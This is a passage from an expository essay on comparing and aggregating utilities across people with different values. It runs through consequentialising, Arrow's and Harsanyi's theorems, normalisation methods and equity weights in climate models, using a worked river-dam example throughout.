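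Philosophers have debated a similar manoeuvre in ethics. Act-consequentialists hold that an act is right when no alternative has a better outcome. Their critics describe acts that seem wrong despite having the best outcome, such as breaking a promise for a slightly greater benefit. To "consequentialise" a critic's theory is to keep the consequentialist rule and change the ranking of outcomes until the rule gives the critic's verdicts. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever features of an action the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. A broken promise then counts as a bad consequence in itself. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* explains that an absolute ban on lying can be represented by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

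It matters who does the wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, so under a ranking that everyone shares, Abe should break his. Most people think that he should not. Consequentialisers therefore usually let the ranking depend on who is evaluating, an idea that Amartya Sen defended in the early 1980s. Abe then ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs, but a bystander doesn't have to rank them that way.

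With evaluator-relative value, a single formula can cover both towns on the river, but it only restates the table of utilities. Let *V*(option, town) be 10 for the dam when Upper evaluates it and 0 when Lower does. The town in *V* is where the judge lives, so the formula gives each town its own ranking of the options but gives them no common decision about the dam. One planner can still use *w*(*z*, *i*) to choose, because the place in that function is where something happens.

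Brown describes the worry that consequentialism becomes trivial if every rival theory can be restated as a version of it. "An action is right if and only if it maximises the good" would then amount to "an action is right if and only if it is right". Dreier accepts much of this and argues that two theories that give the same verdicts in every possible case are notational variants, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. If he is right, rewriting many local value functions as one changes only the notation.

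The philosopher Douglas Portmore holds that the ranking needs support of its own, because an agent's reasons for preferring one outcome to another are what make an act right or wrong. This seems to be the right test for *w* too. The special entry for the farming district has such support, because anyone can check that the crop dies above 44°C without knowing which plan the planner favours. If she fills in *w* by working backwards from her favourite plan, that plan will rank first, but she will have learned nothing about whether it is good.

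Even a function that explains nothing can have practical uses. The encyclopedia cites Seth Lazar, who rewrites his own non-consequentialist theory as a ranking to apply decision theory to it. He starts with the theory's verdicts for cases where all the facts are known and derives verdicts for cases where they are not. A planner could try the same with *w*, but she would need cardinal values, which a table that only reproduces her ranking of known maps does not supply.

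A single function is not always available. Brown breaks consequentialism into three conditions and gives examples of moral theories that violate each. One condition is agent neutrality, so on his definition a theory that gives each person a different ranking is not consequentialist. The encyclopedia adds a theory whose verdicts form a cycle, as majority preferences can when three people disagree. No transitive ranking of outcomes can reproduce those verdicts. If a planner's comparisons form such a cycle, no single function can represent them either, even one that includes place as an input.

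### Looking for goods that everyone values alike

Another reply is that the planner should map pleasure and pain instead. For a hedonist like Bentham, temperature, fish and electricity matter only because they cause pleasure and pain, which count by their intensity and duration. On this view, a unit of pleasure is worth the same in Upper and Lower, even though people in the two towns enjoy different things.

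If the map shows total pleasure in each district, homogeneity holds automatically. An extra unit of pleasure has the same value at every level, so each midvalue is halfway, and all the weights are equal. Instead of 1,200 value judgments, the planner needs 1,000 estimates of how temperature affects pleasure, at five points per district. These are estimates of fact, so evidence can correct them. A hedonist and her critics could run the same study of how heat affects people in the farming district and expect to agree on the result. The obstacle is measurement, as it was with the health ratings from 15 countries, where people may just have used the scale differently.

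Hedonism is also not neutral on Lower's conviction about the river, since it counts people's distress about the dam but gives the belief itself no weight. The encyclopedia lists other consequences that few people accept, such as a duty to lobotomise people who would then enjoy simple pleasures without intellectual discontent. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by ranking some kinds of pleasure so high that enough of them would outweigh any amount of the lower kinds. But then a unit of pleasure no longer has a fixed value, and someone has to decide which kinds are higher.

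A utilitarian can give up hedonism and still judge outcomes by their total value, because most of the claims that make up classic utilitarianism are logically independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But if she also counts knowledge or wild rivers as goods, she has to weigh them against pleasure, and people in different places may disagree about the weights.

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They treat a household as a small producer that combines purchased goods with its own time and skills to make what it really wants, which they call commodities. In their model, households share one utility function *U*(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₘ) over these commodities but differ in what each commodity costs them to make, its "shadow price".

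Stigler and Becker's main example is music. In their model, people want music appreciation, which they produce from listening time and skill. Listening builds skill, so an hour of music yields more appreciation later in life than it did earlier. Stigler and Becker therefore explain why a person listens to more and more good music by a falling shadow price of appreciation rather than a change in her tastes.

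The same reasoning could apply to the river. Perhaps people in Lower value fish more because they grew up learning to catch and cook them, so an hour by the water gives them more than it would give someone from Upper. If so, we would expect people from Upper to value fishing as much after enough practice. A planner should then treat Lower's loss from the dam as partly a loss of useful skills, and she could try to make up for it by giving people time and help to develop others. Building people's circumstances and skills into what they value is close to the idea of extended preferences, which some economists use to compare utilities between people.

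Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and that it is easy to list things it cannot yet explain, such as why societies with polygynous families are so rare today. They ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. The thesis risks explaining too much, because an economist who can always suppose some unobserved skill can account for any difference between two towns, much as a consequentialiser can account for any moral theory. The explanation is more useful when researchers can separately measure the hidden factor, such as schooling or years of practice.

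Their theory was also built to explain behaviour, whereas a planner has to evaluate outcomes. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, argues that tastes are indispensable for both purposes, however intractable they are. Even with a common *U*, the planner would need to learn what people in each place can produce from a cooler summer or a free-flowing river. Some differences also do not look like differences in skill. The planner could fit Lower's objection to the dam into the theory by describing it as demand for a commodity called "living rightly beside a river", which people in Lower are especially good at producing. But the planner would again be counting the belief only as a benefit to the people who hold it.

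## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

In the river example, the dam and no dam tie because both towns' utilities run from 0 to 10, but that range is arbitrary. If we double Upper's utilities, it gets 20 from the dam, 8 from the weir and 0 from no dam. Upper would still make every choice it made before, including choices between gambles. But the towns' combined utilities are now 20 for the dam, 12 for the weir and 10 for no dam, so the dam wins. If we halve Upper's original numbers instead, no dam wins.

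Adding 100 to each of Upper's numbers would not have changed the ranking, because every option's total would have risen by 100. So a planner who ranks options by their sums doesn't need to match the two towns' zero points. She only needs to know how many of Lower's units one of Upper's units is worth.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could establish an exchange rate between people's utilities: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." He explained how he came to this view in a 1938 comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He had read about an official in India who explained Bentham's system to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not see how to prove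 him wrong.

Robbins claimed that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is a value judgment, which a planner brings to the evidence. As an article in Mises Wire points out, he did not dismiss comparisons of different people's utility as meaningless. He did not want governments to stop making them either, and he called the practical implications of his dispute with other economists "very slender".

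Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, replies that people can make at least crude comparisons. If one family is healthy and safe and another is suffering in a concentration camp, hardly anyone doubts which is better off. This example compares levels of well-being, but a utilitarian sum requires comparing gains and losses, such as whether Upper would gain more from the dam than Lower would lose.

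### What a planner can do without a common scale

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow worked out what happens if a planner knows only how each person ranks the options. He asked for a rule that meets four conditions when there are at least three options:

- Whatever rankings people have, the rule produces a complete and transitive ranking for society.
- If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, society does too.
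- Society's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become society's.

No rule meets all four conditions, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls "startling". Majority voting, for example, fails the first because majority preferences can form a cycle.

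Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal utilities do not avoid Arrow's theorem if nobody can compare them across people, even though they carry information about how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Suppose the planner is ranking the dam against no dam. Independence allows her to use only two numbers from each town, and Upper's are 10 and 0. Since Upper's zero and unit are arbitrary, the numbers could just as well be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999. She can learn from them only that Upper prefers the dam, which she already knew from its ranking, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

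d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, explain that it takes at least three measurements to compare one person's gains in an informative way. The weir gives Upper 40% of the difference between its worst and best options, but the planner can only see this if she looks at all three options together. Suppose both towns valued the weir at 9 instead of 4. Neither would rank the options any differently, so Arrow's conditions would not let the weir move up in society's ranking, even though it would now be an excellent compromise. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, uses an example like this to explain a common objection to independence.

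Suppose instead that the planner can compare gains, because she knows that one unit of utility is worth the same to Upper as to Lower, though each town's zero is still arbitrary. She keeps independence and the Pareto principle and adds anonymity, which requires that it does not matter which town gets which utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the plain sum is the only rule that meets these conditions.

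The river example shows why. Suppose a better weir would give each town 5. By anonymity, the dam's (10, 0) is as good as (0, 10), so we can compare (0, 10) with (5, 5). The zero point of Lower's scale is arbitrary, so we can subtract 5 from Lower's utility in both, which leaves (0, 5) and (5, 0). These are the same numbers in a different order, so by anonymity they are equally good. The better weir is therefore as good as the dam. The actual weir gives each town 4, so by the Pareto principle it is worse than the better weir, and therefore worse than the dam.

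If a planner can compare levels of utility but not gains, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that the same conditions, plus two others that look mild, require her to use a different rule, leximin. It favours whichever option is best for the worst-off person and breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off. Leximin selects the weir, because the worse-off town gets 4 from it and 0 from either of the other options.

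So whether the towns should compromise depends on which comparisons the planner thinks she can make. This weakens the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves point out that assuming she can compare gains but not levels already builds in the sum's indifference to how utility is distributed. In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, Maskin calls that assumption "somewhat arbitrary" and derives a similar result for a planner who can compare both gains and levels. None of these results gives her a way to find a common unit.

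### Equal ranges and equal variances

One way to put people's utilities on a common scale is relative utilitarianism, which assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best, then adds up the scaled utilities. Dhillon and Mertens showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) that this is the only rule that meets a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to the independence condition, which no longer requires society's ranking to ignore the strength of people's preferences. Their result also answers how much weight each person's utility should get in the sum, which Harsanyi's aggregation theorem leaves open.

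Brandl points out that relative utilitarianism assumes the difference between the best and worst outcomes is equally large for everyone. This is hard to believe about a single decision. If Lower would run out of drinking water and Upper would only pay more for electricity, the rule still gives both towns a range of 1. One of the best reasons to add up utilities instead of litres was that water does more good in a drought, and this scaling removes that reason.

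The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes a canal to carry the river to a distant city. Upper hates the idea and rates it −10, while Lower rates it 0, as bad as the dam. Upper's utilities now range from −10 to 10, so after rescaling it gets 1 from the dam, 0.7 from the weir and 0.5 from no dam. Lower still gets 0, 0.4 and 1. The totals are now 1 for the dam, 1.1 for the weir and 1.5 for no dam. Adding the canal, which neither town would choose, has broken the tie in Lower's favour.

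Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss this kind of rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). They mainly ask how to compare moral theories when someone is unsure which is true, but they argue that the same methods apply to people. They call a method narrow if it rescales everyone's utilities anew for each decision. Every narrow method can produce a cycle, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. For example, when there are only two options, scaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives each person's favourite a 1 and the other option a 0. Adding these up just counts votes, and majority voting can produce such a cycle.

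A broad method sets the scale once, using all the options a person might ever face. It avoids the cycles, and it lets a decision matter more to one town than to another. But the planner would have to know how a dam compares with everything else that could happen to the people of Lower. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they are looking for a standard of what is right, even if it is hard to apply, but it is a more serious problem for someone who has to decide about a dam.

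Sen objected in 1970 to giving everyone's utilities the same range, because it would be just as symmetrical to give everyone's worst option 0 and make the utilities of all their options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues try to do better by asking which method gives everyone "equal say", meaning equal influence over the outcome. One candidate is to equalise variance, the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. They define equal say in two ways. Under the first definition, reasonable further assumptions can support equal ranges or equal variances, among other methods. Under the second, they can support equal variances but not equal ranges. They tentatively conclude that variance is the best thing to equalise.

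The two methods can disagree. Suppose the four options have these utilities instead:

| Option | Upper | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | 10 | 0 |
| Weir | 1 | 10 |
| No dam | 0 | 10 |
| Canal | 0 | 0 |

The two ranges are already equal, so the weir wins under relative utilitarianism, with 11 to the dam's 10. But Upper cares about almost nothing except the dam, so its utilities are less spread out than Lower's, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 compared with 5. To equalise the variances, we multiply Upper's utilities by about 1.19. The dam then wins, with 11.9 to the weir's 11.2.

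It would be hard to tell the towns that 1.19 is the true exchange rate between their welfare. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by one of the collaborators on the work, says that the work failed "in a certain sense" because it found no clearly best method. It also says that, apart from dictatorship, no normalisation that respects the Pareto principle is immune to lying. Under equal ranges, for example, Upper could claim to get nothing from the weir, which would lower the weir's total to 10 and tie it with the dam.

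Equal scaling is easier to defend as a matter of fairness. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the "utility monster", someone whose preferences are so strong that maximising an ordinary sum would give him nearly everything. We might scale down his utilities to give other people a say, even if we thought he really would benefit that much. But then we would no longer be maximising total well-being, which was Bentham's reason for adding utilities.

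### Money as the common scale

Economists often avoid the problem by measuring gains in money. If Upper would pay up to $8 million to get the dam instead of its worst option, and Lower would pay up to $2 million to avoid the dam, the dam creates more value in dollars. Under one version of this approach, the Kaldor-Hicks principle, a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never actually pay them.

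Using willingness to pay as the common scale assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Pivato objects that this favours the rich, since an extra dollar usually matters less to them, and that a wealthy minority can buy the policy it prefers. Even among the poor households surveyed in Ghana and Kenya, willingness to pay rose with consumption.

In the example with four options, everything depends on how many of Lower's units one of Upper's is worth. Call this rate *r*. The dam scores 10*r* and the weir scores *r* + 10, so the dam wins when *r* is above 10/9, or about 1.11. If each town's willingness to pay is proportional to its utility, the methods compare as follows:

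| Common scale | *r* | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1 | Weir |
| Equal variances | 1.19 | Dam |
| Money, if Upper would pay $8 million and Lower $2 million | 4 | Dam |
| Money, if Upper would pay $2 million and Lower $8 million | 0.25 | Weir |

The two rows for money could describe the same towns before and after a factory moved from one to the other, without anyone changing their view of the river.

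### Imagining being someone else

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a scale based on extended preferences. We can imagine having another person's tastes and character as well as their circumstances, and an extended preference is a preference between lives imagined this way. Someone might prefer being a fisher in Lower who loves the river to being a shopkeeper in Upper who has cheap electricity and no interest in fish. If everybody had the same extended preferences, a single utility function could represent them, and we could use it to compare any person's situation with any other's. This scale would not depend on wealth or the list of options.

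Harsanyi argued that everybody has the same underlying preferences. If two people want different things, something must have caused the difference, such as their upbringing or biology. If the description of the alternatives includes all of these causes, nothing is left that could make people disagree. Stigler and Becker's theory of tastes works in a similar way.

The philosopher John Broome argues that this is a mistake. In Broome (1993), *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, he imagines someone who cares more about comfort and less about excitement as she ages. If *c* is comfort, *e* is excitement and *t* is her age, this function could represent her preferences:

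*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

Suppose she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. Using natural logarithms, *U* is about 3.85 when she is 40 and 3.93 when she is 60. This increase does not mean she likes getting older. Multiplying *U* by 100/*t* preserves her preferences between comfort and excitement at any given age, but the new function falls from about 9.63 at 40 to 6.55 at 60. Neither change is meaningful, because age here is a cause of her preferences and not something she has preferences about. The function contains a separate ranking for each age and no information about how ages compare.

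Broome argues that Harsanyi's universal function has the same defect. It is the same for everyone only because it includes everything that causes people's preferences, and it ranks lives differently for each set of causes. The fisher and the shopkeeper each have one of these rankings, and the function does not combine them into a shared one.

Broome compares being an academic with being a financial adviser. He prefers the academic's life, with an academic's character and pay, because he values adding to knowledge. He knows he would not value it in the same way if he were a financial adviser, but that doesn't change what he values now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference.

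Broome finds a better argument mixed in with this one. If I took on all the fisher's characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for the fisher. The same is true for anyone else who imagines living it. Rational and well-informed people should therefore agree about which life is better, as long as they prefer what is better for them. Broome accepts all of this except the final assumption. He and the financial adviser could both be rational and well informed and still give different weights to knowledge and luxury, and he doubts that there is always a fact about which life is better.

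People in Upper and Lower may disagree about whose life is better for the same reasons that they disagree about the dam. If someone from Upper thinks that one of Upper's units is worth two of Lower's, the dam beats the weir by 20 to 12. If someone from Lower thinks that one of Lower's units is worth two of Upper's, the weir beats the dam by 21 to 10, counted in Upper's units. A planner could try to combine their extended preferences into one ranking, but a problem like Arrow's then arises again. *Aggregating extended preferences* describes this problem and recommends solving it with rules that violate independence.

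In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) think that extended preferences make more sense than many critics suppose, but conclude that they are not a promising way to rescue the view that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. Broome has no doubt that we can compare different people's well-being. He thinks the comparisons have to rest on something other than preferences, which means giving up the main reason preferences appeal to economists: they show up in what people choose.

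### Regional weights in climate models

Climate economists have to choose a common scale whenever they add up damage in different countries. RICE, a model that William Nordhaus and Zili Yang published in 1996, divides the world into regions and computes the policy that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Like most such models, it assumes that extra consumption benefits people less as they get richer. The simple function *u*(*c*) = log *c* has this property, because the benefit of one more dollar is 1/*c*. A dollar then does 25 times as much good for someone who lives on $2,000 a year as for someone who lives on $50,000.

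If the weights were equal, the best policy in such a model would include large transfers from rich regions to poor ones, whatever happened to the climate. Moving $1,000 from the richer person to the poorer one would lower the first person's utility by 0.02 and raise the second's by 0.41. Nordhaus and Yang avoided this result by using Negishi weights. The economist Takashi Negishi had shown in 1960 that a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with larger weights for people whose utility rises less from an extra dollar.

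With the logarithmic function, each person's Negishi weight is proportional to their consumption, so we can use 50,000 and 2,000 as the weights. An extra dollar adds 50,000 × 1/50,000 = 1 to the weighted sum if it goes to the richer person, and 2,000 × 1/2,000 = 1 if it goes to the poorer one, so a tiny transfer gains nothing. The $1,000 transfer now lowers the weighted sum, because the richer person's loss subtracts about 1,010 and the poorer person's gain adds only 811. For small changes, using Negishi weights amounts to adding up dollars, as willingness to pay does.

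The usual defence is that a climate model should find an efficient climate policy and leave redistribution to other policies, since cash would often help poor people more cheaply than cutting emissions. This argument would be more convincing if rich countries were making the transfers. If they are not, the people who suffer the damage go uncompensated, because the Kaldor-Hicks principle requires only that compensation be possible.

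The main alternative is equity weighting, which counts everyone's utility equally and then converts the total into money. A dollar of damage in region *i* gets the weight (*c*ᵣ/*c*ᵢ)^η, where *c*ᵢ is consumption per person in that region, *c*ᵣ is consumption per person in a reference region, and η measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. The logarithmic utility function corresponds to η = 1.

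The choice of weights affects the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose a tonne does $20 of damage in the rich region and $10 in the poor one. Without weights, the social cost is $30. With equity weights that use the rich region as the reference and η = 1, the poor region's damage has a weight of 25, so the social cost is $20 + 25 × $10 = $270. Raising η to 1.5 increases that weight to 125 and the social cost to $1,270.

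With the poor region as the reference and η = 1, the social cost is $20/25 + $10 = $10.80. This is the same loss of utility as $270 in the rich region, because a dollar is worth 25 times as much to people in the poor one. But it matters who pays to cut emissions. If we just add dollars, a cut that costs $100 a tonne in the rich region is not worth making and one that costs $20 a tonne in the poor region is, but equity weights reverse both results.

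Equity weighting also changes published estimates of the social cost of carbon a great deal. The US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate from 2023, $190 for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, uses no equity weights. David Anthoff and Johannes Emmerling found in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2019) that equity weighting raised the social cost of carbon by a factor of about 2.5 from the perspective of the United States. Earlier studies had found larger effects, partly because they used a single number for aversion to inequality between regions and between generations, while Anthoff and Emmerling separated the two.

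In 2021, Frank Errickson and colleagues estimated, without equity weights, that a tonne of methane does $933 of damage. With equity weights, their central estimate was $8,290 from the perspective of the United States and $134 from that of sub-Saharan Africa. Most of the sixty-fold gap between the two weighted estimates comes from the choice of whose dollars to count in, as with the $270 and the $10.80.

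A planner cannot learn from climate measurements whether η should be 1 or 1.5. But she may not need to settle that to reject a scale on which a dollar matters equally to someone living on $2,000 a year and someone living on $50,000, because Pivato lists transfers from the very rich to the very poor among the policies for which crude comparisons are enough. The economist Elizabeth Stanton criticised Negishi weights in 2011 for freezing the existing distribution of income between regions. The weights also fit badly with how the same models treat time. Modellers usually give less weight to a dollar of damage in 2100, partly because they expect people to be richer by then, so they already compare what a dollar does for richer and poorer people living a century apart.

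## Harsanyi's theorem and what happens when people also disagree about facts

The choice between equal weights and Negishi weights matters only if a planner should be adding utilities in the first place. The strongest argument that she should is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It makes no use of extended preferences, and the planner does not need a common scale beforehand. Harsanyi assumed that:

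- each person's preferences over lotteries meet the four conditions for expected utility;
- the planner's ranking of the same lotteries, which she makes on behalf of society, meets them too;
- if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

He proved that the planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to her choices:

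*S* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

If she also accepts the Pareto principle for lotteries, all the weights are positive. The theorem requires everyone to agree on the probability of each outcome in a lottery.

### Why the utilities have to be added

The river example shows how the proof works. Suppose the options are the dam (10, 0), the weir (4, 4), no dam (0, 10) and the canal, which both towns now rate 0. Let the planner's utility be 0 for the canal, *D* for the dam and *N* for no dam. Harsanyi's assumptions don't fix *D* or *N*, but once both are given, they determine her utility for the weir.

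A lottery with a 40% chance of the dam, a 40% chance of no dam and a 20% chance of the canal gives each town an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, the same as it gets from the weir. Both towns are indifferent between the lottery and the weir, so the planner must be too. Since she maximises expected utility, the lottery is worth 0.4*D* + 0.4*N* to her, and the weir must be worth the same. If *a* = *D*/10 and *b* = *N*/10, the weir is worth 4*a* + 4*b* to her, a weighted sum of the towns' utilities.

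The same reasoning works for any option whose utilities are not negative and add up to 10 or less. Options with a higher total need one more step, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* using an example of two people who like different fruit. Suppose a treaty would give both towns 10. Even odds of the treaty or the canal give each town an expected utility of 5, and so does a coin toss between the dam and no dam. The planner must therefore be indifferent between the two gambles. Half the value of the treaty equals half of *D* plus half of *N*, so the treaty is worth *D* + *N*, or 10*a* + 10*b*.

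This argument doesn't require the towns to value similar things. Upper's 10 might come from electricity, and Lower's from fish or a conviction about rivers. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* points out that the argument works with any account of what makes a situation better for someone, whether it appeals to pleasure, desires or a list of goods. So if "intractable" means that no single function can meet reasonable conditions once values differ, Harsanyi had an answer, because a weighted sum, and only a weighted sum, meets his conditions.

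He could not tell a planner what the weights should be. Any positive *D* and *N* satisfy the assumptions, so she still has to choose a common scale in one of the ways already described. Sen also complained that the theorem starts from one fixed set of preferences, which leaves the planner free to change the weights whenever somebody's preferences change. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a version that covers every possible combination of utility functions and keeps the weights the same throughout. But his version assumes that the units of utility already have meaning, so the planner must choose a scale before she can use it.

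Treating each town as one person hides the effect of population, because the theorem is about individual people. If the planner gives similar residents equal weights and Lower has ten times as many of them as Upper, Lower's interests count ten times as much. *Other-centered ethics* calls large groups of this kind "utility legions". A benefit to a million people counts a million times as much as the same benefit to one, which can outweigh everything else a planner cares about.

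Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each person has an expected-utility function to add, and the respondents in Ghana and Kenya who refused every cash offer may not have one. However, versions of the theorem exist for incomplete preferences.

### Do the numbers measure well-being?

Some readers are suspicious of how much Harsanyi's theorem derives from such mild assumptions. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* applies the same reasoning to holidays. Suppose we care only about how far away a holiday is and how long it lasts, each on a scale from 0 to 1. We like the most distant trip with no time at the destination as much as the longest holiday at home. We define the remoteness of a lottery between two trips as the average of their remoteness, weighted by their chances, and treat duration the same way. If we also value lotteries by their expected value, then the value of any holiday is its remoteness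 plus its duration. But the same derivation would work if we measured remoteness by the logarithm of the distance. Value can't be linear in both distance and its logarithm, so the reasoning must go wrong somewhere.

The premises are better justified in the river version. "Average remoteness" is just a definition, and nobody has to be indifferent between two lotteries because they have the same average remoteness. The towns' utilities, by contrast, come from their own choices between lotteries. Upper is indifferent between the weir and a 40% chance of the dam, and the planner has a reason to care about that. The post is still right that the assumptions are much stronger together than they look separately. Together, they require the planner to evaluate lotteries by expected utility and also defer to people who do the same.

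Tying utilities to lotteries invites another objection, which Sen raised in the 1970s and John Weymark made more precise in 1991 in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The objection is that nothing in the theorem shows that these utilities measure well-being. Suppose each town is cautious about gambling with its well-being, so that its utility is the square root of its well-being. The dam gives Upper 100 units of well-being, for a utility of 10, and gives Lower nothing. A grander weir would give each town 36 units, for a utility of 6 each. Total well-being is 100 with the dam and 72 with the weir, but total utility is 10 with the dam and 12 with the weir. With equal weights, Harsanyi's planner builds the weir, while a planner who follows Bentham builds the dam. Adding up square roots of well-being favours the worse-off, as prioritarianism, a rival of utilitarianism,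 recommends.

Harsanyi never fully engaged with this objection. He answered that anyone who agreed to maximise a weighted sum of these utilities but refused to call them welfare was carrying out a "camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks he was entitled to that attitude. In her view, the word "well-being" was too imprecise before decision theory to settle how large one gain is compared with another, so Bentham's doctrine was indefinite and Harsanyi proposed one way of making it definite. She calls Sen's objection "a semantic storm in a teacup", though she accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum. Broome and Mathias Risse had defended Harsanyi earlier. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that they had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he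 and Sen had missed, but he did not think it was enough to make their defence succeed.

A hedonist may find Greaves's reply hard to accept. If pleasures have real intensities, it is a question of fact whether a town's utility is proportional to its pleasure or to the square root of its pleasure. But the planner has a single function either way. Sen and Weymark question whether maximising that function is the same as maximising total well-being.

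### Fair chances and equal results

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the planner herself should maximise expected utility. Suppose she gives the towns equal weights, so the dam and no dam are equally good. A coin toss between them has the same expected utility as building the dam outright. Many people would say the toss is better, because it gives Lower a chance. A planner who agrees with them violates Independence.

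The same assumption rules out the weir as the best option. Each town values the coin toss at 5 and the weir at 4, so by the Pareto principle the planner must prefer the toss too. The toss is worth the average of *D* and *N* to her, so either the dam or no dam must be at least as good as the toss, and therefore better than the weir, whatever weights she uses. A planner who thinks the weir is best has to give up either expected utility or the Pareto principle for lotteries.

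Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper, arguing that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality". Diamond's view also faces a practical difficulty. Suppose the planner's coin comes up for Upper. She now has to choose between building the dam and tossing again. If a toss is better than simply building the dam, she should toss again after every result, and she will never build anything.

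The obvious response is that Lower has already had its chance, but this treats "a dam after a fair toss" and "a dam without one" as different outcomes. If the planner lists them separately, she can prefer the toss without violating Independence. Harsanyi's theorem still applies as long as being treated fairly is good for the people of Lower, because their utilities can then reflect it. I think this answers Diamond's example, though the planner has to describe outcomes in more detail and assess more utilities. As with the consequentialiser's broken promises, she also needs an independent reason for including the extra detail.

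Other critics reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. The two gambles described earlier each gave both towns an expected utility of 5, but even odds of the treaty or the canal always leave the towns equal, while a toss between the dam and no dam always gives one town everything. Someone who values equality for its own sake will prefer the gamble on the treaty, and Greaves acknowledges that such a person has a principled reason to reject the Pareto assumption. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that neither town cares which gamble it faces, so a planner who prefers one gamble does so for nobody's sake. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the principle as an expression of ethical individualism, the view that only what is good for individuals counts. An egalitarian who rejects that view will not find the proof convincing.

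### Agreeing for opposite reasons

So far the towns have agreed about the odds, but real communities often disagree. Upper's engineers may think the fish will survive a dam, while people who fish in Lower are sure they won't. Economists represent such cases with a framework that Leonard Savage developed in 1954, in which each person has a utility function and their own probabilities for events. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler use an example about a duel to show what can go wrong.

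Two gentlemen can fight a duel, or either can back down. Each gets a utility of 1 if he wins, −5 if he loses (and dies) and 0 if there is no duel. Each is 85% sure he will win.

| | Chance that A wins | Utility if A wins | Utility if B wins | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman A | 85% | 1 | −5 | 0.1 |
| Gentleman B | 15% | −5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two | 50% | −2 | −2 | −2 |

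Both gentlemen prefer the duel to no duel, so by the Pareto principle the planner should prefer it too. But if she gives them equal weight, the duel is worth −2 to her whoever wins, so she prefers no duel. She would favour the duel only if she gave one gentleman more than five times as much weight as the other and was confident that he would win.

Another example shows why the planner is pushed towards taking one person's side. Suppose Upper cares most about electricity and expects the next decade to be wet, while Lower cares most about fish and expects it to be dry. Plan A runs the turbines if the decade is wet and protects the fish if it is dry. Plan B does the reverse. Both towns prefer Plan A, because each expects to get what it wants. For the planner, the difference in expected utility between Plan A and Plan B is

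[*P*(wet) − *P*(dry)] × [*S*(electricity) − *S*(fish)]

This is positive only if both brackets have the same sign. She can expect a wet decade and put electricity first, as Upper does, or expect a dry one and put fish first, as Lower does. She cannot take her forecast from Upper and her priorities from Lower, even if Upper has the better meteorologists and Lower has more at stake.

Mongin proved a general result of this kind in 1995. He assumed that everyone, including the planner, meets Savage's conditions, and that people's beliefs and tastes differ enough. If the planner follows every strict preference that everyone shares, she must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If she accepts the full Pareto principle, no ranking meets all the conditions.

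This problem arises when people differ in both values and beliefs, as we should expect of communities that have lived differently and learned different things. Harsanyi's theorem shows that differences in values alone don't cause it. Differences in beliefs alone don't either, because the planner can use the utility function everybody shares and average their beliefs.

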